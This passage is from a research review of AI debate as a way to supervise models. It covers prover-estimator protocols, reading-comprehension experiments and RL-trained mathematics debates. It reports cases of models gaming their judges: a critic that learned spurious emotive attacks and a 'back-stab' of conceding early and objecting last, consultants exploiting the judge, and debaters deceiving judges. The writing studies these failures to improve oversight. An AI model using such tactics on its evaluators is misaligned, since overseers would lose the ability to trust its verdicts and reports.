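4. The proposer picks one sub-claim, and turns 2 to 4 repeat for that sub-claim.
5. After the last split, the proposer says whether the estimator's probability for the chosen sub-claim is too low, too high or about right, and the judge rules on whether the sub-claim is true.

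The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains. In the table, d is the number of splits, k counts down from d to 1, and ρ is a number fixed in advance that measures how fragile an argument may be. The direction is +1 if the proposer said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right".

| When | What the proposer gains |
|---|---|
| Opening | 1/ρ^(d+1) if a random draw from the estimator's probability matches the proposer's answer |
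| Each split | (1/ρ^k) × direction × (drawn result − estimator's probability for the claim) |
| Verdict | direction × (judge's verdict − estimator's probability for the last sub-claim) |

A computer produces the drawn result by randomly marking each sub-claim "true" or "false" according to the estimator's probabilities, then working out whether the claim would hold (1) or not (0). This reward penalises an estimator whose probabilities for the sub-claims do not fit the probability it gave for the claim.

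In a debate with one split and ρ = 4, suppose the proposer uses the flawed 100-step argument. The estimator knows the claim is false but cannot find the flaw. It gives the claim a probability of zero and says exactly one step is false, equally likely to be any of the 100, so each step has a 99% chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the proposer gains nothing at the split. The proposer then picks a step and says 99% is too low. It gains 0.01 if the step is correct and loses 0.99 if the step is flawed, which averages out to zero. Saying 99% is too high also averages out to zero. In ordinary recursive debate, an honest critic choosing a step at random would lose 99 times in 100, but here the proposer gains nothing on average from an argument whose flaw neither player can find.

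An honest proposer needs a way to beat an estimator that doubts everything. In Li and colleagues' example, the claim is that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and 66 of them do. An honest estimator would give this claim a probability of 1, and the proposer would gain the opening payment of 1/16, or about 0.06. A dishonest estimator that gives it a probability of zero must also say that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the assumption, which brings the average probability for each down to 74% or less. The proposer picks a paper rated at 74% or less and says "too low", and the judge confirms it. The proposer then gains at least 0.26, so the estimator loses more by lying than it would have by being honest.

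This doesn't work for a true claim that needs all 100 of its steps to be correct. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 99% probability, as the honest one did for the flawed argument. The honest proposer then gains only 0.01, less than the 0.06 it would have received from an honest estimator, so the estimator does better by lying.

### The stability condition

The stability condition excludes such fragile arguments. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's truth value has at most a probability ε of changing,

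P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Overturning the claim about the 66 papers requires changing 17 of them, about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. With 100 necessary steps, a 1% chance of change in each is enough to overturn the claim if exactly one step changes every time, so ρ is 100. Developers could set ρ to 100 to admit such arguments, but this would reduce the opening reward in the one-split debate from 1/16 to 1/10,000.

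An honest proposer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, if it knows the answer to every sub-claim and its splits are stable. Against a dishonest proposer, some estimator can always limit the proposer's average earnings to that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. This limit does not require stability, so when arguments are fragile, the protocol rejects true claims instead of accepting false ones.

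Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If an ordinary recursive debate splits claims three times, into 99 sub-claims each time, a critic choosing at random would catch a single flaw about once in 970,000 debates. With ρ = 4, players could get a useful training signal from on the order of 64 debates.

The estimator may need much more computing power than the proposer, though. The proved limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for splits into q sub-claims, which is about a billion when q is 10, so the guarantee is practical only for splits into a few sub-claims. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step and, according to the paper, "cannot be run". The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The July 2026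 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She and Christiano had found it hard to tell obfuscated arguments from long honest ones that an error at any of many steps could undermine. The stability condition excludes honest arguments of this kind, so although the new rules protect the judge from false claims, they do not help it recognise true claims with only fragile support.

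### Training the players by reinforcement learning

In *When Debate Fails*, presented at an AAAI Summer Symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) reported what they describe as the first full test of the protocol with trained language models. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct.

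The proposer and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou later repeated the experiment with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both much more capable than the players, stood in for the human judge. The verdict on each leaf was the majority vote over several checks.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each batch. The estimator learned after every iteration from the judge models' labels for the sub-claims. Its loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the label (0 or 1). An estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores zero. The proposer learned only after every fifth iteration, through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with a penalty for moving away from its starting model.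 Its reward was meant to encourage splits that led to correct final answers and exposed the estimator's errors.

Neither the proposer nor the estimator clearly learned anything from training. As a baseline, Guan and Hou ran untrained models on 300 questions, and the Brier score varied widely. Some of the zero scores occurred because the estimator failed to give a valid probability. With training, the score varied somewhat less at first but never improved steadily, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative. Training hardly changed the proposer, as its KL divergence from the starting model was almost flat.

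The larger models did no better. Their Brier scores still fluctuated heavily, and the proposer's reward stayed close to zero. In a sample debate from the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim misrepresented the original claim, and the next was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that several of the theory's assumptions did not hold. The estimator was not well calibrated, the splits were not coherent enough to be stable, neither player was close to a best response, and the rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

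### Whether the protocol, the models or the training failed

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training, not just to scale. Their evidence for this is weak because the proposer had so little training. It was updated only every fifth iteration, or about 20 times in 100 iterations. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to run 120 iterations, which would be about 24 updates on the same schedule. Guan and Hou also write that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a proposer that had barely changed.

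Guan and Hou also did not reward the players as the protocol requires. In the protocol, the estimator loses what the proposer gains, and the judge rules only on the last sub-claim. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on labels, which should have been easier. The estimator still failed, which suggests that the models were too weak, the sub-claims too incoherent or the labels too noisy. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

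The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws, so the test does not show whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate with a challenger, but they do not report results for either one or how often the final answers were correct. The failure therefore mainly reflects the small models and the short, noisy training run.

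The protocol still makes training difficult because it requires calibrated probabilities for claims in free-form language and gives little reward for being right. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the opening reward is 1/256, while the judge's verdict can change the result by up to 1. If the judge makes random errors on a tenth of the leaves and the proposer always disputes the estimator's probability, the noise in the average verdict reward would take about 6,000 debates to shrink to the size of the opening reward. Guan and Hou used different rewards, so this does not explain their result, but a faithful test of the protocol would face the same problem.

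Li and colleagues' later protocol removes some of these difficulties. Their critic can win by showing that a split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a sub-claim at random, using odds calculated from the proposer's own claims, so it does not have to estimate probabilities. Honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the proposer's, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends several estimator updates for each proposer update. Li and colleagues expect their version to be more stable to train.

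A better protocol can spare the judge from following the whole argument, but the judge still has to be right about the leaf. In prover-estimator debate, the final payoff depends on the judge's verdict, so training teaches the estimator to predict the judge. Suppose the judge always accepts a certain false leaf. The rules allow the proposer to lead the debate there, and an estimator that gave the leaf a probability of 1% would then lose 0.99, about 16 times the opening payoff in the one-split example. The estimator does better to give the leaf a high probability, and a false claim that depends on it can then pass unchallenged.

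Guan and Hou also plan to begin their future experiments with the judge. They would first use leaf claims that a computer can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and resume training only once the judge's verdicts were stable enough to learn from.

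## Reading-comprehension debates: stronger debaters, more accurate judges

Much of the evidence that stronger debaters make the judge more accurate comes from earlier debates about reading comprehension. The debaters can read a story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. These debates already used the automatic checks that Guan and Hou plan to start from. A computer marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text of the story.

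Most of the questions come from QuALITY, the dataset Guan and Hou used. Researchers pick questions about old science-fiction stories, which judges are unlikely to have read. They prefer questions that most people get wrong after 45 seconds with the story but get right with unlimited time. Each question has four answers. The researchers keep the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting, and assign one to each debater, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

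One debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) concerns why a family is travelling together. One debater argues that they are missionaries and quotes a relative who looks forward to having many babies in a new community. The other argues that they want to make money and quotes the grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars. A genuine quotation can support the wrong answer, so the judge has to decide which quotation bears on the question.

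### Early debates between people

The first experiments found no benefit from debaters' arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), experienced writers argued for one of two answers to a question about a story. They wrote up to 500 characters and picked one to three extracts from the story. Other people then chose between the answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

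Parrish and colleagues' follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added replies attacking each argument. Judges had up to five minutes with the material. Judges who saw the story and the extracts answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Judges who also read the arguments answered 72.8% correctly, and 72.2% after reading the replies, a difference that was not statistically significant. All these judges could search the story, so they did not depend on the debaters.

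Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. They also let the judge question the debaters and choose when to stop, with a small points penalty for each extra round. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

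With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Skilled people seem to have made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, though neither change was statistically significant. Consultancy was less accurate with humans because they lied better, fooling the judge in 40% of the cases where they defended the wrong answer, compared with 13% for GPT-4. The comparison is also imperfect because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters partway through the study, and the participants changed over the same months.

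In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so a more skilled debater might have won. Michael and colleagues caution that the dishonest debaters may also have missed winning strategies, which are harder to spot afterwards. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the judge stopped after a single round, too soon for either debater to have answered the other.

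### Selecting arguments that persuade the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used language models as debaters and varied their persuasiveness, mainly with best-of-N, in which a debater generated several arguments and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most convincing one. GPT-4-Turbo could not see the story and read each argument beside a dummy reply that only asserted the other answer. It was also the main judge, so this method optimised the arguments against the judge.

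In their other method, a second model writes several critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to revise the draft. Debaters using this method were more persuasive than those using no selection, but less persuasive than those using best-of-N.

Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, using the Elo ratings familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, and each argues both sides of every question, the first wins with probability

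1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating 141 points higher than Claude 2.1 with no selection, which corresponds to winning 69% of the debates between them. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing for the right answer and for the wrong one. Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the right answer, and the gap between the two ratings was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

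Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. All three models that served as judge were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The table shows the results for the strongest debaters.

| What the judge has | Accuracy of model judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

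A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half the gap between an uninformed judge and an informed one. The 60% baseline for people is less reliable because it comes from a separate set of 24 questions, whereas the human debates used 47.

The trend is only partly evidence about optimisation pressure. The best predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used, and a better model can find better quotations without being optimised against the judge. Arnesen and colleagues also report that the relationship between skill and accuracy was ambiguous among debaters at GPT-4's level. Ratings from model judges are also an imperfect measure of what persuades people. Human judges were about equally accurate with two weaker debaters whose ratings differed by 139 points, and less accurate with either than with GPT-4-Turbo.

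In debates of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed steady. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. Human judges got 12% of debates wrong, and in two-thirds of those the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited human accuracy more than the judges did.

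Their voting experiments give a rough idea of how many errors were random. Combining the verdicts of several people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Asking GPT-4-Turbo repeatedly and taking the majority verdict removed only 19% of its errors, so most of the model's errors look systematic. It is unclear whether voting among people corrected the judges' mistakes or those of honest debaters.

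### Why stronger consultants lowered accuracy

In consultancy, the same kinds of selection had the opposite effect. The more often a consultant persuaded the judge, the less accurate the judge became. Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose the judge believes a share a of the consultants defending right answers and a share b of those defending wrong ones. Since each side comes up half the time,

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

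Suppose consultants argue for the right and wrong answers equally often, and the judge believes them 90% of the time overall. The judge must then believe at least 80% of the consultants arguing for the wrong answer, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. If the judge always believes the consultant, accuracy is 50%. In a debate, the judge has to reject one side, so a general willingness to believe arguments does not lower accuracy in this way.

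Khan and colleagues also found that selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. They suggest that earlier training had made the models better at defending right answers than wrong ones, so the dishonest consultants had more room to improve.

An invented model shows how the same skills can raise accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy. Suppose that skill s adds 1.0s to the strength of a case for the right answer and 0.8s to that of a case for the wrong answer. If the judge of a debate between equals responds only to the difference, then

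P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2s))

The judge is right 55% of the time at s = 1 and 73% at s = 5. Swapping the two coefficients, so that skill helps the wrong side more, changes these figures to 45% and 27%. If skill helps both sides equally, accuracy stays at 50% however skilled the debaters are. Judge accuracy therefore depends on the right side's advantage over the wrong side. Khan and colleagues' separate ratings measure this advantage directly. A lead of 35 Elo points for the right side corresponds to 55% accuracy, and a lead of 174 points corresponds to 73%.

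In consultancy, the judge has no opposing argument for comparison. Suppose the judge believes the honest consultant with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and the dishonest one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8s)). At s = 2, these probabilities are 88% and 83%, and judge accuracy is 52.4%. At s = 5, they are 99.3% and 98.2%, and accuracy is only 50.6%. The honest consultant's advantage, 0.2s, has grown from 0.4 to 1, but the judge now believes both consultants almost every time.

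In the model, the coefficients stay fixed as skill increases, but in practice they may change. A story contains a limited amount of good evidence. Once a debater has found it, further gains in persuasion may have to come from presentation, which could help a false case as much as a true one.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tests debate on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. In the other six, which cover mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge sees everything the debaters see. In the main comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters and consultants, and the judge was either the same model or a weaker one.

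Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was also more accurate with debate than when answering without help. Every judge was more accurate when it could read the text than when it relied on a debate.

On text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more accurate without a debate. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had less to learn from them.

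Debater skill also affected judge accuracy less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. When the text was hidden from the judge, accuracy rose modestly with debater rating. On the other text-only tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together, accuracy varied little, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer did not clearly grow with skill. The researchers suggest that a judge who can work on the question independently depends less on what the debaters write.

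Best-of-4 selection raised the debaters' ratings without significantly raising judge accuracy. In the invented model, this would mean that it helped both sides about equally. The selection was lighter than in most of Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the debater's own model, rather than the judge, chose the best argument. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to judge accuracy either.

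### Training the debaters

Best-of-N is only a stand-in for training. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2 on QuALITY questions. Each debater gave one opening argument without seeing the other's. Its reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer. The judge was trained on the correct answers at the same time.

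On 500 new questions, judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of every strength, so the rise reflects the judge's training. For any one version of the judge, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' ratings and its accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues had to retrain the judge before freezing it so that any change in accuracy would come from the debaters. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time before those consultants had any training in persuasion, and in Khan and colleagues' study it had agreed with the strongest ones over 90% of the time. By the arithmetic above, a judge that agrees this often cannot be accurate in consultancy, which would make debate look better than it is. GPT-4-Turbo was also overconfident, so its verdicts gave little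 information about how much better one speech was than another.

Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on about 1,600 transcripts from the two earlier studies with human judges, along with those judges' verdicts and confidence. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two debaters' names. The resulting judge was calibrated, meaning that when its confidence was 70%, it was right about 70% of the time.

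The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate speeches by people and GPT-4, then trained with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of outputs, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The standard version records only which output was better, while the variant also uses how much better the judge considered it. If the judge's confidence in a debater is C₀ with one speech and C₁ with another, the target probability of preferring the first speech is

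P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₀ − C₁)))

with γ = 7 for debate. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of 80%, while 0.60 and 0.59 give 52%, so the debater learns little from a trivial difference. Training moves the model's own preference towards this target. That preference is

P_model = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log r₀ − log r₁)))

where r₀ and r₁ are how many times more probable each speech has become than it was before DPO, and β = 0.5. A small extra term in the loss encourages the model to keep preferred speeches probable.

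The pairs came from self-play, in which the model debated a copy of itself over two turns. One side wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, which produced four transcripts and three pairs. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that debater across the transcripts that contained the speech. Each of the two training iterations added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. The debaters' reward never depended on the correct answers.

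Training raised the debaters' win rate against other checkpoints from 31% to 67%. On 433 held-out questions, the frozen judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters trained only by imitation (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge's accuracy improved with debater skill on both easier and harder questions.

To find out why, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy. The figures are averages over the training checkpoints.

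| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side in a separate conversation, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written without seeing each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Judge accuracy showed no clear relationship with the consultant's skill in any of the consultancy formats. However, Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants only for single consultancy, so they did not test training for the two stronger formats. When they repeated the experiment with one speech per side, judge accuracy in consultancy also rose with the consultant's skill, but the trend was not statistically significant.

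Most of debate's accuracy advantage over single consultancy came from giving the judge both sides. Replies added little, and judges were as accurate with one speech per side as with two. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on refutation being easier than lying, but the judge in this experiment seems to have relied mainly on comparing two sets of evidence.

Training also led debaters to quote 96% more words from the story and consultants to quote about 70% fewer, although the figure for consultants is noisy. Nearly all the quotations in the trained consultants' second speech repeated those in their first. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of them had learned to exploit the judge they trained against. Repetition can help a right or wrong answer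 equally, so learning to use it would raise a consultant's win rate without making the judge more accurate.

### Hidden text, checked quotations and limited pressure

Hiding the text makes the debaters useful even if the judge cannot follow a difficult argument, because every genuine quotation gives the judge new information. Khan and colleagues found no such benefit when the same model debated and judged with nothing hidden. On nine of ten benchmarks, debate was less accurate than the model answering alone. A Claude 2 judge did not improve with GPT-4 debaters either. These results suggest that the gains on QuALITY came more from better selection of evidence than from better reasoning.

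The judge also needed quotations it could trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotation system, accuracy fell because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. When they instead kept the quotations and removed the arguments, accuracy was higher than with both, so free-form argument helped dishonest debaters more than honest ones in these debates. Checking a quotation against a story is simple, but debates on other subjects would need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations or experimental data.

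Assigning sides ensures that one debater always defends the right answer, and the judge knows that exactly one of the two is right. But it also forces models to defend claims they may have learned to avoid. Khan and colleagues' debaters often conceded when they were assigned the wrong answer, which makes the judge look more accurate than it would be against a debater that kept defending that answer. Choosing tempting wrong answers and revising the prompts reduced the problem.

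A deployed system would usually choose which answer to argue for. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* approximates this by analysing only cases where a model's assigned answer matched the one it would have chosen. On the hidden-text tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen correctly 88% of the time. In debate, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right answers.

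The optimisation pressure was also modest. Best-of-16 shifts the distribution of a single argument by a KL divergence of about 1.8, while Gao and colleagues took best-of-N to a KL divergence of about 10. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off beyond N = 16, and Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model for only two iterations. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rises before it falls, so a rise under light pressure does not show that accuracy would keep rising. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

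## Mathematics debates in which the critic learned to mislead the judge

In a set of mathematics debates, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that a trained critic learned to confuse the judge, though with blunt assertions rather than obfuscated arguments. The proposer still became more accurate. The researchers describe the experiment in a research update, *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (RL stands for reinforcement learning).

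Unlike the reading experiments, these debates had no hidden text, and the proposer chose its own answer. Wells and colleagues were interested in training AI systems to do alignment research. They expect developers would use the proposer's work directly, without a debate, so they mainly measured the proposer's accuracy.

### The players, the judges and the four kinds of training

Wells and colleagues took their questions from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, a model with 30 billion parameters, played both proposer and critic. The first judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model with 8 billion parameters, and the second was the same Qwen model that the players started from. Neither judge was updated during training.

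| Training | What comes before the reward | Who decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Proposal | Judge |
| Two-turn debate | Proposal, critique | Judge |
| Four-turn debate | Proposal, critique, proposer's rebuttal, critic's final reply | Judge |
| Verifiable reward | Proposal | Comparison with the known answer |

Wells and colleagues expected consultancy to perform worst, because an unopposed proposer might exploit the judge's biases, and verifiable reward to perform best. Ideally, debate would perform almost as well as verifiable reward without access to the known answers.

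The researchers had more difficulty with debates in which both players propose an answer. Without assigned sides, the two players often offered essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Assigning one player to criticise a single proposal produced more meaningful disagreements.

### Proposer accuracy rose while judge accuracy fell

On held-out questions, proposer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate produced accuracies between those of consultancy and verifiable reward, as expected. With the Qwen judge, the accuracy curves for all four methods were close together. That judge could tell correct answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so even consultants received a fairly reliable reward.

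In the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct answers as its four-turn run went on, but the increase was slower and smaller.

An improving proposer can lower MCC, and it can also lower the accuracy of a judge that rejects most correct answers. But Wells and colleagues also saw the judge reject a larger share of correct answers, which an improving proposer does not cause by itself.

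Training without a critic can produce the opposite error, in which the judge accepts wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using verdicts the models gave without seeing a reference answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%, so by the end the judge must have been accepting over 90% of the wrong answers.

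Wells and colleagues now think developers may want to use their most capable model as the judge, partly because researchers at AI companies seem to consider recent models at least as aligned as earlier ones. Their Qwen run suggests that a judge as capable as the players slows judge hacking but does not prevent it.

### Harsh critiques and late attacks

Wells and colleagues read transcripts to find out how the critic was winning. It had learned to attack every proposed solution, repeating in strong, emotive language that the solution was incomplete or did not meet the standard of a proof. The weak judge appeared unable to resist these attacks, which the researchers call spurious critiques.

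In four-turn debates, the critic also learned to open by telling the judge that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. It then declared the proposal incorrect in its final reply, which the rules did not let the proposer answer. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. The extra turns therefore did not test the critic's objection. A judge that penalised players for contradicting themselves, as in cross-examination, might have resisted this tactic.

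### How a proposer can improve under a deteriorating judge

The proposer has an incentive to give the best answer it can even when the judge will probably reject it, because training scores each answer relative to others on the same question. The algorithm runs eight debates per question and subtracts the proposers' average reward from each proposer's reward to get that answer's advantage. It then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It does the same for the critics, using the critics' own average.

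Suppose half the answers in a group are correct. If the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, the average acceptance rate is 55%, so correct answers have an average advantage of +35 percentage points and wrong ones −35. If the critic later drives acceptance down to 20% for correct answers and 5% for wrong ones, the average falls to 12.5% and the advantages shrink to +7.5 and −7.5. The proposer still learns to prefer correct answers, but more slowly.

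| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 85% | +35 | −35 |
| 20% | 5% | 57.5% | +7.5 | −7.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 20% | 42.5% | −7.5 | +7.5 |

More generally, let c be the share of answers that are correct, and suppose the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

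advantage of a correct answer = (1 − c)(a − b)

advantage of a wrong answer = −c(a − b)

A harsh judge can still train the proposer to be correct, provided that it is harsher towards wrong answers than towards correct ones. If it is equally harsh towards both, the proposer gets no signal on average, and if it is harsher towards correct answers, training teaches the proposer to be wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for a whole training run, using a simplified model of GRPO. If w is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

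dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate, J is a − b, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J stays positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however many mistakes the judge makes. The formula implies that the last few wrong answers would take about six times as long to disappear under the second judge in the table as under the first. Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python code. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

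GRPO divides each advantage by σ, whereas Wells and colleagues only subtracted the average. Dividing by σ partly compensates for a harsh judge. From the first row of the table to the second, the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers shrinks by a factor of 4.7 without the division and 3.1 with it. When half the answers are correct, the divided gap equals twice the judge's MCC, which falls from 0.70 to 0.23 between those rows.

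A weaker signal is also noisier in small groups. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and the judge accepts or rejects each one. The judge in the second row rejects all eight in a third of groups, and the proposer learns nothing from those groups. The judge in the first row gives eight identical verdicts in only about one group in a thousand.

### When a wrong answer is more persuasive than a correct one

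All of this assumes that the judge treats every wrong answer alike. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, make the same assumption when they prove that the expected reward is a scaled and shifted version of true correctness. They warn that real errors can depend on what an answer says, and cite evidence that language models used as verifiers accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began by promising to solve the problem step by step.

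A proposer that discovers such a phrase can get worse even if the judge still favours correct answers on average. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, and three ordinary wrong answers, which it accepts 20% of the time. The eighth answer is wrong but so polished that the judge accepts it 95% of the time. The judge's average acceptance rate for wrong answers is still only 39%. But the polished answer has an advantage of +31 points and each correct answer has +26, so training favours the polished answer most.

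This danger is greatest in consultancy, where nobody points out the mistake. Even a critic that attacks every answer may lower the judge's acceptance rate more for polished wrong answers than for correct ones. This could help explain why debate did better than consultancy with the Llama judge, but Wells and colleagues did not test it.

### What the critic earns, and who speaks last

Wells and colleagues blame the spurious critiques on two features of the rules. The critic is rewarded for persuading the judge that the proposal is incorrect and has no separate incentive to be honest. It also speaks last in both the two-turn and four-turn debates. Because both judges showed the same pattern, Wells and colleagues expect these rules to cause similar problems with other models and tasks.

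The critic's incentive to mislead grows as the proposer improves. A critic that always tells the truth can win up to half its debates when half the proposer's answers are wrong, but only one in ten when 90% are correct. It can win more only if the judge makes a mistake. Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer partly so that no player would have to lie, but the critic, unlike a debater in the 2018 game, cannot win by agreeing with a correct answer.

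The critic learned to make spurious critiques even though the players' instructions included a note about seeking the truth. Wells and colleagues distinguish a training run's starting conditions, such as prompts and initial weights, from its rules, such as the order of turns and the basis for the verdict. They suspect that the effects of the starting conditions may fade with more training, so they are more interested in changing the rules.

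One of their suggestions is to penalize the critic heavily if the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. But the proposer would then have an incentive to call every critique spurious, and somebody would have to decide whether the proposer was right. If the same judge decides, the penalty helps only when a single critique is easier to judge than the whole solution.

Wells and colleagues also suggest having both players make their final statements simultaneously. The critic could then no longer tailor its last statement to the proposer's, and the proposer could use its own to warn the judge about an attack it expected. But the critic would still gain by attacking correct answers. They also wonder whether different instructions for the judge, which chose among three verdicts, would reduce the hacking. They do not know whether these changes could produce a robust protocol or whether subtler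 failures would keep appearing.

### One seed and one dataset

The published curves come from a single random seed, although Wells and colleagues say their other experiments were consistent with these curves. They estimate that 100 steps of four-turn training cost about $250, so three repeats of four such runs would cost about $3,000.

The researchers also admit that they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. Debate's lead over consultancy may therefore partly reflect better prompts. The decline in the judge's accuracy is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it happened despite the extra work.

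The cause of the gains in proposer accuracy is also unclear. The players could write at most 768 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, which Kenton and colleagues think weakened them artificially, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to solve problems in less space. Wells and colleagues also did not test a critic that stays fixed while the proposer trains. The research group Arcadia Alignment made a similar comparison using best-of-N and could not detect any overall benefit from optimising the critic as well.

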